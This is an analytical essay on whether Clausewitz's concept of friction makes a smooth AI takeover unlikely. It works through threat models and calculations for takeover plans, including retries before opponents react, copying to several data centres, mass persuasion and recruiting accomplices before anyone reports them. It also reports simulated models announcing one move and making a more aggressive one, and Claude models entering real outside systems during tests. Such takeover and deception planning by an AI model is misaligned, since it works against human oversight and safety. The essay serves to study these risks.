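# Clausewitz's Concept of Friction as an Argument Against Smooth AI Takeover

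## Friction in Clausewitz and the argument about AI takeover

In military theory, friction means the many small difficulties that make simple actions hard in practice and pull results away from plans. The term comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought against revolutionary France and Napoleon and left an unfinished study of war that was published after his death. Some writers have applied his idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that an AI trying to seize power from humanity would meet friction as any general does, and that the familiar stories of AI takeover leave it out. People who consider such a takeover a serious possibility reply that a capable enough AI could absorb the difficulties or work around them.

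### What Clausewitz meant by friction

Clausewitz summarized friction in *On War*: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." In Book I, Chapter 7, he illustrated it with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey by evening, four or five leagues on a good road with hired horses. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and after a great deal of trouble he is glad to reach the next station and a miserable bed. Each mishap is too minor to be worth recording, but together they spoil his day. Clausewitz thought friction was the only idea that captured, in a general way, the difference between real war and war on paper.

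An army suffers from this more than a traveller does because its parts are people, each with his own friction, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. From outside, the army looks like a machine in which the order goes to the battalion commander, discipline holds the battalion together, and the whole should turn like a beam on an iron pin. But a real machine has friction only at the few points where parts rub, while an army has it everywhere, so chance can disrupt any part of it. Mist hides the enemy, stops a battery from firing at the right moment and keeps a report from the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

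Book I names several sources of friction. Clausewitz treats danger and bodily exertion as fundamental causes, partly because exhausted people judge events differently from rested ones, and partly because nobody can fix in advance how much effort troops will give. Another source is poor information. Clausewitz warned that most reports in war are false or doubtful, and that fear multiplies the errors. An inexperienced officer is worst off when false reports happen to agree, each confirming and enlarging the last, until he acts on them in haste and realizes he acted foolishly. Later writers use "fog" for this part of friction, the trouble caused by missing, late, false or contradictory information. Chance is also a source, and Clausewitz thought it played a larger part in war than in any other human activity.

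Clausewitz thought that most of the strain on a commander comes from his own side, and only a small part from the enemy's direct resistance. While his men fight willingly, he needs no great force of will, but once things go badly "the machine itself then begins to offer resistance", and he has to force the army forward.

A commander with a strong will can overcome friction, but doing so wears out the army. Talent also helps. Clausewitz wanted a general to have *coup d'oeil*, the quick grasp of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study, and the resolution to act on it while the evidence is still faint. He rated intellect highly, and repeated with approval Napoleon's remark that some of a general's problems would be worthy of Newton or Euler. But he had also seen very clever people who could not make up their minds, and he did not treat intelligence as a substitute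 for resolve.

At the end of Book I, Clausewitz asked whether any oil could reduce friction in war and named only one: habituation, the practical experience of war. He compared the experienced soldier to someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room, where a novice sees only blackness. No general can supply this experience on demand. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, though he thought them worth more than people supposed, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is half acquainted with it. He also advised states that had long been at peace to take in foreign officers who had seen fighting. In his view, nobody can learn friction from theory. If that holds for minds in general, it is the point in *On War* that most challenges the expectation that a superior intellect could think its way to power.

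Planning is still useful despite friction. The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy goes back to a later Prussian, Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote in 1871 that no plan of operations could be sure of surviving the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Clausewitz devoted the eighth book of *On War* to the "Plan of War". As he described it, strategists draw up the plan and then go into the field with the army to amend it, because some of the guesses behind it will turn out wrong. A good plan allows for the enemy's likely replies. He told commanders to keep to their first opinion in doubtful cases until a clear conviction forced them to change it, since alarming news on the day usually looks worse than it is. He also observed that surprises seldom overthrow a plan completely and more often make people hesitate. Friction in Clausewitz uses up time and strength and makes action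 less precise, but a commander who expects it can allow for it in the plan.

Writers still use Clausewitz's idea of friction. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts used the Persian Gulf War to show that friction persists among modern forces. A newsletter essay, *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs*, uses the idea to argue against forecasts that AI will replace office workers.

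### Takeover, smooth and otherwise

An AI takeover happens when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains decisive power over humanity against its will. A takeover need not kill anyone, though in many versions everyone dies. The AI in these stories is usually a superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, traces the risk to an agent that is the first to gain a cognitive and strategic edge large enough to defeat the checks and balances that normally contain the powerful.

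A takeover is smooth if the AI's plan runs to completion with few failures, delays or effective countermoves. A rough takeover might still succeed after decades, several attempts and the loss of most of its early gains. Popular scenarios tend to describe smooth takeovers. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the one titled "Race", a superintelligent AI comes to dominate the galaxy, and humanity dies out except for a few survivors kept rather like pets.

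That summary comes from *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025). Lindsay, who studies technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dismisses the story. His main objection is that AI better than humans at everything is very unlikely to exist, because machines lack the commitments and judgement that command depends on. Each advance in AI makes that position harder to defend. The argument from friction is less vulnerable to such advances, because someone making it can assume that a superintelligence exists and still question how much it could accomplish.

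### Elkus's essay

Adam Elkus makes the argument most fully in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*. He begins with a brilliant villain who has no usable body and plans to rule the world by bribing, blackmailing and deceiving accomplices. Elkus embellished this scenario from one by the science writer Stuart Ritchie, who had drawn on the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that criminals already steal, extort and break into important systems entirely over the internet. Elkus adds a second scenario, from LessWrong, in which a company's language model, built to maximise profit, starts hacking, escapes, and gets China and Iran to cooperate with it. Within weeks American society is in ruins. The model then exploits divisions inside the Chinese government to get more computing power, and humanity is soon finished.

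Elkus contrasts these with Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, with a small circle around him, and shut out his policy and military advisers. He depended on other people for intelligence about how Ukrainians would respond, for collaboration during the invasion, and for unrest to weaken the government in Kyiv. Informants had reasons to tell his spies what they wanted to hear, the spies had the same reasons to please their superiors, and so on up to Putin, whom nobody dared contradict. Elkus also blames bad military planning and bad luck, but he puts most weight on these flattering reports. A planner cut off from the action cannot easily tell that his own side is misleading him.

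His central charge is that in the doom stories "it is only human beings that encounter friction." People fumble and quarrel, while the machine never has serious trouble getting anyone to do what it wants, even though it has no body and depends on others for every physical act. He complains that writers on AI safety have worked hard on how machines might misinterpret human wishes but have barely considered how humans might thwart a machine's plans. Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares, and much of the online economy runs on fake users and fake clicks. An AI that learned about humanity from such data would be learning partly from fraud. Elkus's other example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when public health bodies, despite their great collective resources, could not get the American public to wear masks as they advised. They had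 to choose the right policy and also foresee how millions of people would react to it, which was harder.

Elkus concedes that none of his objections "decisively refute" the doom scenarios, and he says the fear of AI catastrophe should not be dismissed. But he considers the scenarios bad fiction, because in them human vice and folly only ever help the machine.

The Putin case partly supports him, because it shows how a planner who commands a state can fail by depending on people who have reasons to mislead him. But we would expect a more capable planner to avoid some of what went wrong, such as the poor planning and the false beliefs about Ukrainian resistance. We also can't infer from one failed invasion how often such plans fail, and plenty of conquerors have succeeded with subordinates no more honest than Putin's. Russia also fought on for years after its opening plan collapsed.

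Elkus proposes a comic ending for a better story, in which the would-be conqueror simulates the trouble that humans would give it, finds the result unbearable and settles for running a social media company, which goes no better in simulation. This ending raises a further difficulty, because a machine able to foresee friction that well could instead pick a plan with fewer helpers, allow more time, or wait. Clausewitz likewise wanted a good general to know about friction so that he could overcome it where possible and not expect more precision than war permits.

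### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs like this:

1. To take over, an AI must carry out many actions in the world.
2. Each action meets obstacles that thought alone cannot remove.
3. The obstacles accumulate.
4. So a smooth takeover is unlikely.

The claim that thought cannot remove some obstacles rests partly on the limits of prediction and partly on the time physical experiments take. Elkus supports it mostly with examples of uncooperative people. He does not use danger and exhaustion, which Clausewitz considered root causes of friction, presumably because an AI feels neither.

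The four steps do not show that takeover is unlikely in any form, though many readers will draw that stronger conclusion. Clausewitz's traveller had a difficult journey but still reached the station. To show that any takeover is unlikely, a sceptic must also argue that the failures would stop the AI for good, either because it could not recover or because people would notice and prevent another attempt.

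### How fast do obstacles add up?

A simple calculation illustrates the claim that obstacles accumulate. Suppose a takeover plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and one failure ruins the plan. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the plan would probably fail. For the whole plan to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need about a 99.7% chance.

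If the AI can retry each failed step once without penalty, a step defeats the plan only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all twenty steps then rises to 95%, even though the AI is no more skilful than before.

Retries help less if opponents react to the first failure. Suppose that opponents notice one failure in five and end the whole attempt when they do. A step then has a 95% chance of succeeding at once and a 3.8% chance of failing unnoticed and succeeding on the retry (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). Its total chance of success is 98.8%, which gives the whole plan a 79% chance. The results for other cases, including a plan of a hundred steps, are as follows.

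| Second chances and detection | Twenty steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 36% | 0.6% |
| One retry, no failure noticed | 95% | 78% |
| One retry, one failure in five noticed | 79% | 30% |
| One retry, half of failures noticed | 59% | 7% |

The inputs are invented, and nobody knows how many steps a takeover would need or how reliable each would be, so the pattern is more informative than any single figure. Once opponents notice some of the failures, more retries help the AI very little. If they notice one failure in five, unlimited retries would raise the chance of completing a twenty-step plan only from 79% to 81%. Longer plans are also less likely to succeed, which gives an AI good reason to prefer short ones.

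Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. It treats every unrepaired failure as fatal, whereas Clausewitz thought surprises mostly cause delay and hesitation, so it may make takeover look too hard. It also gives each retry the same 95% chance of success as the first attempt, which makes takeover look too easy. If a step failed because the planner believed something false, as Putin did about Ukrainian resistance, a retry based on the same belief will probably fail too. If only half of retries work, the chance of completing all twenty steps, assuming no risk of detection, drops from 95% to 60%. The AI has to find out why a step failed before a retry is worth much, and that takes time.

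The whole plan can also be tried more than once. An AI, or a series of different AIs, that made three independent attempts at the 36% plan would have about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that early failures did not provoke a response that prevented later attempts. So the argument from friction depends less on how many things go wrong than on whether the AI can repair them before its opponents react. A sceptic who wants the stronger conclusion has to show that people would notice the failures, understand them, and act while they could still stop the AI.

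## Unreliable information and the limits of prediction

A planner may lack knowledge because nobody recorded the fact it needs, because someone recorded it falsely, or because no calculation can predict next month from what it knows about today. Clausewitz's general faced all three problems at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Greater intelligence helps with all three, but much more with some than with others.

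### Facts nobody has recorded

Suppose an AI has read everything humans have written and has to predict whether a certain guard would take a bribe. If nobody has ever offered him one, no document contains the answer. The AI can still reason from his debts, his quarrels with his employer and how similar people have behaved. If it is more intelligent than we are, it will infer more from this evidence than we would, and some of what looks unknowable to us may only be something nobody has tried to infer.

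Inference has limits, though. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. An honest guard and a corrupt one who was never offered a bribe may leave exactly the same records, and those records won't change the odds however long the AI thinks about them. It has to get new evidence by asking, watching or running an experiment. Intelligence helps it choose where to look, but looking takes time and some access to the world, and it may alert people.

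Hurricane forecasters have this problem even though AI now does much of the forecasting. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the US National Hurricane Center, said that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure, as his specialists do, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A later system might read the data without them, but someone would still have to send the aircraft that collect some of it.

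Old records are also a poor guide to events unlike any in them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI weather models have trouble with extremes that have no precedent in their training data. An AI takeover would have no precedent either. Coups, wars and pandemics offer partial parallels, but an AI would have no record of how governments and crowds respond to an AI takeover.

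### Data that others have falsified

In Elkus's essay, Putin had plenty of reports, but they were flattering. A more intelligent planner is better able to detect false reports, because a lie has to be consistent with everything else the planner knows. A real fuel reserve should leave traces in deliveries, invoices and lorry movements, so a machine that reads all of these records can notice when they don't match a reported reserve, which a busy general would miss. It can also ask questions to which it already knows the answers and see who lies.

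Judging how strongly agreement between sources supports a claim is harder. Suppose each informant is right 80% of the time. One favourable report then multiplies the odds that the news is true by four (0.8/0.2), and ten independent reports multiply them by 4^10, or about a million. But if all ten informants repeated the same rumour, their reports together count as only one. A planner that started with even odds and treated the reports as independent would be almost certain when it should be 80% sure. Clausewitz's inexperienced officer made roughly this mistake when misled by false reports that happened to agree. A more intelligent planner can avoid it only by finding out that the reports have a common origin, which the informants may have good reason to hide.

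Opponents who lie can also adapt to whoever is checking. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust even though the record of past moves available to them showed the pattern.

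The models usually predicted their rivals' moves fairly well, but they made some of their worst errors under deadlines. In one game, Claude held a commanding lead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign instead, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

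Payne built such accidents into the game to imitate fog. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move. Accidental escalation occurred in 86% of matches. That figure mostly reflects the game's settings, since an accident rate of several per cent per move is enough to produce it in an average match of about thirty moves, counting both sides. The models' responses to the accidents are more informative. The other side could not tell an accident from a deliberate escalation and sometimes mistook one for the other. Some models whose own moves had gone wrong planned to profit from the confusion.

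More capable models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and a real planner could check announcements against satellite pictures and intercepted messages. But more capable opponents would also lie better. To see through deception, a planner has to be better at detecting lies than its opponents are at telling them.

A planner can also misjudge sound evidence. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests and had discounted evidence that those systems were real. It also found that such biased reasoning has generally become rarer in its newer models, so a sceptic of smooth AI takeover should not rely on it lasting.

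### Futures that cannot be computed

In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. Heninger (2023) used such a system in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* to argue that some abilities have a ceiling no intelligence can pass. The essay is part of an investigation of chaos by Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI.

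Heninger simplifies the pinball table to three round disks of radius R, arranged in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The ball moves at constant speed without friction and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

The ball's path, if extended, would miss the centre of the disk by a distance b. The ball strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to its incoming path. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ, so the two paths diverge by an angle of 2dθ after the bounce. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db/(R cos θ). Because cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R.

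With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error of 10^-10 m, roughly the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the disk dead centre while the other missed it.

We can turn the formula round to find how far ahead prediction works. If the initial error is e and the player can tolerate an error of D, the number of predictable bounces is at most

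N = log(D/e) / log 5.

The number of bounces that can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely adds log 1000/log 5, or about 4.3, predictable bounces, and another thousandfold improvement adds only the same number again. For a tolerance of 2 cm, an initial error of a millimetre allows a prediction of about two bounces, a micrometre six and a nanometre ten. Extra computing power does not extend the prediction, because the geometry is already easy to calculate.

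Heninger treats the width of an atom as a hard limit on precision. Quantum mechanics alone would permit much finer measurement of something as heavy as a steel ball, so the twelve-bounce limit on prediction is not quite the law of nature he makes it. But his main point holds, because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Even a millionfold improvement on an atom's width would add fewer than nine bounces.

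### How far ahead AI can forecast

The atmosphere is chaotic too, and AI has clearly improved forecasts of it. According to eNCA, Google DeepMind's general weather model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. When Hurricane Isaias threatened the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). An extra day matters a great deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate, but the gain is still only one day. Brown also warned that individual models' projections can change wildly from one run to the next, so his forecasters compare and blend several models.

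AI weather models get part of their advantage from ignoring detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models learn how small, fast motions in the air affect large weather patterns without having to track the small motions, where errors grow fastest. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather in 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. Forecasts from the version with one-hour steps, which keeps more of the fast detail, were useful for only 2.0 days. How far ahead a forecaster can predict therefore depends partly on how much detail it needs, and a planner that needs only the broad outline can predict further ahead.

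Nobody is sure how far ahead weather can be predicted. Scientists have long put the limit at about two weeks, and one estimate cited by Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, suggests that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics only to about 15 days. Vonich and Hakim took 732 starting points from 2020 and adjusted the initial conditions until DeepMind's GraphCast model reproduced the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in the longest runs forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But they found these conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict, and it is unclear whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. In a different model the same conditions cut errors by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from correcting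 GraphCast's own faults.

We should be wary of declaring limits on prediction too early. According to one old estimate, a system would need about 10^30 years of weather records to learn to forecast from them alone, but today's AI weather models learn from about forty years of records.

Forecasts of human affairs are closer to what a would-be conqueror needs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for several AI systems,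 although it compares them with human forecasts from 2024.

A tie with the best humans could mean that people and machines are both near the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that machines are passing through the human level as they improve, as chess programs did. The scores fit both explanations, but the gap closed so quickly that there is little reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

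### Planning without prediction

Heninger concludes that if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. This is the weak step in his argument, and he gives a counterexample in the same essay. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They score mostly in the predictable parts of the table and avoid the rest.

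A planner can also control a system it cannot predict. Suppose the player may reach in at every bounce, measure the ball's position and nudge it back to within 2 mm of the intended path. The next bounce increases that error to about a centimetre, and the player corrects it again. Millimetre precision is enough for as long as the player can keep making corrections, whereas predicting just twelve bounces without them required atomic precision. Control is sometimes possible even without measurement. For example, a rigid pendulum will stand upright on its pivot if the pivot vibrates fast enough.

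The remaining option is a plan that works however things turn out. An AI that needs money does not have to predict the price of a particular share if it can earn enough from thousands of small jobs. An AI that might lose a data centre can copy itself to several.

Critics add that the argument from chaos would also rule out much of what humans have achieved. People built cities and went to the Moon even though they cannot predict the weather a month ahead or each other's next sentence. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence would do little better than humans must show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns that exist. Recent gains in hurricane forecasting make that hard to believe.

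It is easier to defend the more modest claim that raw intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued for this claim and concluded that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that where chaos is strong, each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in skill. But it rejects their conclusion, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

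Much of the takeover scenario remains plausible despite the limits of prediction, because an AI can use avoidance, control and robust plans. These methods support plans that build up money, computing power and copies of the AI, and plans that can change course every day. They also support persuasion on a large scale. If a message wins over one person in a hundred, an AI that sends it to 100,000 people can expect about 1,000 converts, give or take 30 or so, without knowing who they will be. The real spread would be wider, because people who talk to each other do not respond independently. Control, however, requires sensors and some means of acting at the right place for as long as the system needs steering, and an opponent might notice any correction.

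Plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions cannot be made to work. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person he meets, and this sets off events that end in factories able to kill everyone. Chaos would make the AI's predictions fail at some step. But AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries about AI rest on a story like that.

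Plans that depend on one person's reaction are a harder case. Activity in networks of neurons can be chaotic, and errors in predicting it typically grow large in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original, so an AI could not rehearse a conversation on the copy and rely on the person giving the same answer. AI Impacts also grants that not all of the brain is chaotic and that much human behaviour is predictable. Fraudsters, for example, can deceive people without simulating their brains. An AI might judge very well how likely someone is to help, but it could not be sure, so a plan that relied on one irreplaceable accomplice could still fail.

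If anyone in a suitable job would do, the AI can try several people. Suppose each has a 10% chance of agreeing, and each who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the approach. An AI that keeps asking people one at a time has about a 69% chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports it. If better judgement of character let it pick people with a 30% chance of agreeing, its chance of success would rise to about 90%.

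## Physical experiments, practice and production

An AI that tries several accomplices or corrects course every day can adapt only as fast as it gets results. Builders commonly wait 28 days to test the strength of new concrete, and being cleverer doesn't shorten the wait. Sceptics of a smooth takeover generalise from cases like this. They argue that an AI that needs new technology to defeat humanity has to find out what works, and that its tests may take just as long however intelligent it is.

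### Luuk's model of discovery

Luuk (2026) makes this argument most explicitly in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk works for the drug company Pfizer, and his main example is drug discovery. There are perhaps 10^33 drug-like molecules. Making a candidate takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. An AI trying to take over could skip the steps that exist to protect patients, but it would still have to find out whether its invention worked.

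In Luuk's model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A share r of them are productive, meaning that a test would lead to an improvement. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

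π = β + (1 − β)r.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first agent therefore finds productive hypotheses about 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses were productive, it would be only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing would work nearly as well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine.

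Luuk then simulated an agent testing 100 hypotheses whose value depended on one another. The agent could test some of them only after confirming others. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. Luuk ran six scenarios at five levels of intelligence, 100 times each, and measured how long the agent took to make every improvement it could find. Most scenarios added useless hypotheses as distractions, and two added compulsory approval delays. The average times in the four scenarios without approval delays were as follows.

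| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Much known, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Little known, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Little known, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |

Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. In the first two rows, adding useless hypotheses raised the cleverer agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, but only because the other agent wasted so much more time. The cleverer agent itself got slightly slower. An AI could be far better than people at research and still take years to do it.

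### What the model assumes

The ceiling of nine follows from treating intelligence (β) as a probability. Since no agent can score above 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one that scores 0.1. If the ordinary researcher scores 0.001 instead, the ceiling becomes a thousand. Luuk's simulation included an agent with β = 0.0009, and in the physical setting the agent with β = 0.9 was 82 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would be. The model also assumes that all agents choose from the same list of hypotheses, whereas a better scientist may think of ones that nobody else has.

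The gap between 902 and 9.4 also comes mostly from an assumption Luuk built in. The perfect chooser needed about nine tests in both settings, but Luuk had made each physical test take a hundred times as long. The simulation assumes that physical tests are slow, so it provides no evidence that they are. If n tests have to happen one after another and each takes time t, the work takes at least n × t. Nine such tests take nine hours if each lasts an hour, and nine months if each lasts a month. Luuk counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts no more than a couple of weeks, which leaves about a day and a half for each of nine successive tests.

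### Can a faster mind shorten the wait?

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could reduce both the number of tests and the time each one takes. They first concede that minds that think a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times as fast. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, only 2.5 times as fast, because the shopper still spends an hour in the store.

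But a fast thinker could shorten the wait, for instance by running many tests at once and learning more from each. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, she can number them in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit position, each containing every compound with a 1 in that position. The positive results show which digits of the working compound's number are 1, and so identify it. She can run all ten tests side by side, so the search takes no longer than a single test. Luuk's agents can't do this, because they run one test at a time and learn from it only whether one hypothesis was right.

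Luuk replies that many tests cannot run in parallel because each depends on the result of the last, and that large-scale experiments take resources and permissions. That seems right, but the sceptic then has to show how long the longest chain of dependent tests would take, because the minimum time depends on that chain. It may be much shorter than the full list of tests.

Better apparatus could shorten each test in the chain. Luuk points out that a new method must itself be tested at the old speed, but he concedes that later tests could then go much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. The omission could matter a great deal. Nine physical tests at 100 units each take 900 units, but an agent that first used one test to check a method ten times as fast would finish in 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Some processes can't be sped up this way. Shortening a ten-year study of how a material ages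 requires finding a quicker measurement that predicts the same result, and checking that prediction also takes time.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment. So people can greatly speed up a slow process when they work on improving it, although the early part of this project still took more than a decade. A faster mind would presumably have found the improvements sooner, but someone would still have had to build the machines.

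Thought can also replace some tests. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could accept it on that evidence, before astronomers photographed the bending of starlight in 1919. But in 1911 Einstein had predicted only about half the bending that he later derived from the finished theory. He corrected the figure by reasoning, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but anyone who had relied on the 1911 figure without testing it would have been wrong. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

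An AI doesn't need a physicist's standard of proof and could gamble on its best theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest it could build devices that work whichever theory is right. That helps when the AI knows what the possibilities are, but a weapon or machine that has to work the first time, against opponents, may still fail for a reason nobody had considered.

### Skills that need practice

Many tasks require more than knowing the facts. Clausewitz thought that only habituation could teach an army to cope with friction, and Reed (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI isolated in a data centre to get better at its own tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure. He therefore disagrees with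 people who expect AI systems doing AI research there to become superintelligent at everything soon. His evidence includes a well-known programming benchmark, on which the people who maintain the software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Reed argues that for most kinds of work, the written record consists of advice and commentary, with few traces of the work itself. Training on it is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work. A more efficient learner doesn't solve the problem, because the relevant data does not exist. Reed also says that he plans for weeks before a game of *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and that his plan is worthless by about the fifth minute.

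AI systems can sometimes practice in simulation. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and far surpassed every human player within three days, without seeing any human games. This was possible because the rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems have sometimes learned to control robots in simulation alone, so some physical skills may also be learnable this way. Reed's argument is more convincing for tasks that depend on customers, voters or enemies, because their preferences may not be known to anyone until they act.

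Another reply is that skills carry over. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the view that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies, mentions a suggestion that a superhuman programmer would have general abilities that let it learn other work with little feedback. Reed doubts that an isolated AI could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to try it on. But AI companies sell their models to as many customers as they can, and an AI at work in thousands of businesses gets practice in negotiation, purchasing and management. Reed accepts that such deployment could eventually produce a superintelligence. His argument therefore points to a slower route to takeover, during which people would see many of the AI's early mistakes.

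### Supply chains and the industrial build-up

George Hotz, whose company comma makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, draws on that experience to object to AI takeover stories. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he lists what goes wrong with hardware: suppliers send the wrong part, a component doesn't meet its specification, a device fails at random after twenty minutes, a chip warps in the oven. Goods take three weeks to come from China by boat, and an AI can't make the boat go faster. Making a chip takes three months, although humans do little of the work.

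Hotz himself calls these problems manageable. A buyer can pay for air freight or order early, and a chip factory that takes three months to make each chip can still finish chips every day. The delay matters most when each design depends on tests of the previous one, since that allows only four designs a year. An AI that can use chips already in the world's data centres doesn't have to wait for new ones.

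Delays matter more to an AI that plans to replace human industry. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and by 2030 humans are in its way. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, finds this unbelievable in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects that such scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack. He notes that they spend tens of thousands of words on how the AI goes wrong and two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. He argues that hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that people would notice the preparations for a coordinated attack.

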